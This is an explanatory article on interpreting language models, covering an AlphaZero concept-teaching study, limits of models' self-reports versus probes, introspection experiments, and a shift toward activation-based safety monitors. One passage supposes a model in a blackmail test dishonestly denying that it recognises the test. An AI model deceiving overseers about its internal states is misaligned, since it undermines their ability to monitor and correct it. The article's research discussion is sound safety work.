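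The researchers kept only the directions that another network could learn from examples and that AlphaZero's games reflected better than human games did. For each remaining concept, they chose chess positions that illustrated it. Four grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions as puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles.

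The study had only four players, so it can't show how much of their improvement came from practice at this unusual kind of puzzle. But it suggests that people can learn a network's concept from examples, without a definition. It also provides a test that a written description doesn't, because people who have learned the concept should choose better moves in positions they haven't seen. A description that sounded plausible but didn't help anyone play better would fail that test.

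Something similar might work for the homework page. The parent could look at pairs of pages that differ along an unnamed direction in the activations, then try to sort new pages the same way. Success would show that the parent had learned the distinction, even without a word for it. But chess is an easier case, because strong programs can usually identify the better move, while two good teachers might disagree about which page suits a child.

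### Asking the model directly

The easiest way to get a description of a model's internal state is to ask the model. A parent who wants a page about Mercury, for example, can ask which Mercury the model would write about, what age of reader it has assumed, and what else it would like to know. The answers may be useful, but they don't necessarily describe the state that would have produced the page, because the question becomes part of the context and the model may draw new conclusions while answering it.

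A November 2026 study compared what a model could report with what a probe could find. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, used recordings of English audiobooks in which software had given every word one of three levels of emphasis. From the text alone, Qwen3.8 27B had to label each word, and a linear probe had to do the same from the model's activations:

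| Method | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Each word's most common label | 62.0% |
| Probe on the word's numbers before any context | 62.9% |
| Probe on the activations at the best layer | 66.7% |
| Asking the model, no examples | 58.6% |
| Asking the model, 500 examples | 62.0% |

Asking the model to label each word was no better than ignoring the sentence and giving each word its usual label. The activations contained information from the surrounding words that the model didn't fully use in its answers. Recalibrating the answers and asking in other ways didn't close this gap.

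The probe learned from more than 116,000 labelled passages, while the model saw at most 500 examples. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the probe's extra training on the labels rather than the model's failure to report what it represents. Context improved the probe by only 3.8 percentage points, partly because the text doesn't settle which words a reader will stress. Two people reading the same text agreed on only 63.8% of the labels. Still, the study is a reason not to treat a model's answer as a complete account of what it has taken from a prompt.

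Models have some ability to report their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic published in October 2025, Jack Lindsey added the direction for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Because he had chosen the concept, he could check the answer. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in the test, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even with the most effective settings. Adding a direction also differs from normal processing, so the 20% doesn't measure how often a model's ordinary reports are accurate.

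The Jacobian lens may help explain why models can report some things and not others. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) calls the small set of patterns that the lens detects "J-space", and reports that Claude can describe the contents of J-space better than the rest of its processing. One could test whether the same is true of emphasis by checking whether the information the probe found in Qwen lies mostly outside J-space.

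A model may also report its internal states dishonestly. In the blackmail simulation, a model trying to pass the test would have a reason to deny recognising it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think a verbalizer is more likely to reveal that recognition, because training rewards it for including whatever is in the activation. A parent asking about a homework page has much less reason to worry about deception, and can ask and then read the page.

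### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses more on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

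Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating its activations into text was proving feasible. The team also sees a more urgent need to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models do more of their work this way, people can learn less from reading what they write, which makes it more urgent to describe their internal states in words. Anthropic also has to investigate cases in which its models have misbehaved, and those investigations often depend on knowing which parts of the context led to an action.

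The most detailed descriptions take a lot of compute to generate, which limits how widely they can be used. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Describing a single layer's activations for a 600-token homework page therefore takes about 300,000 tokens, which is longer than most novels.

A monitor can be useful even when some of its descriptions are wrong, because it only has to pick out conversations for someone to examine. Calculating how much context a prompt needs would require more precision. A description such as "article about the planet, general reader" could alert the parent that the prompt leaves out the child's age, but it doesn't show how strongly the model assumes a general reader, or whether adding "for my daughter" would be enough to change that assumption.
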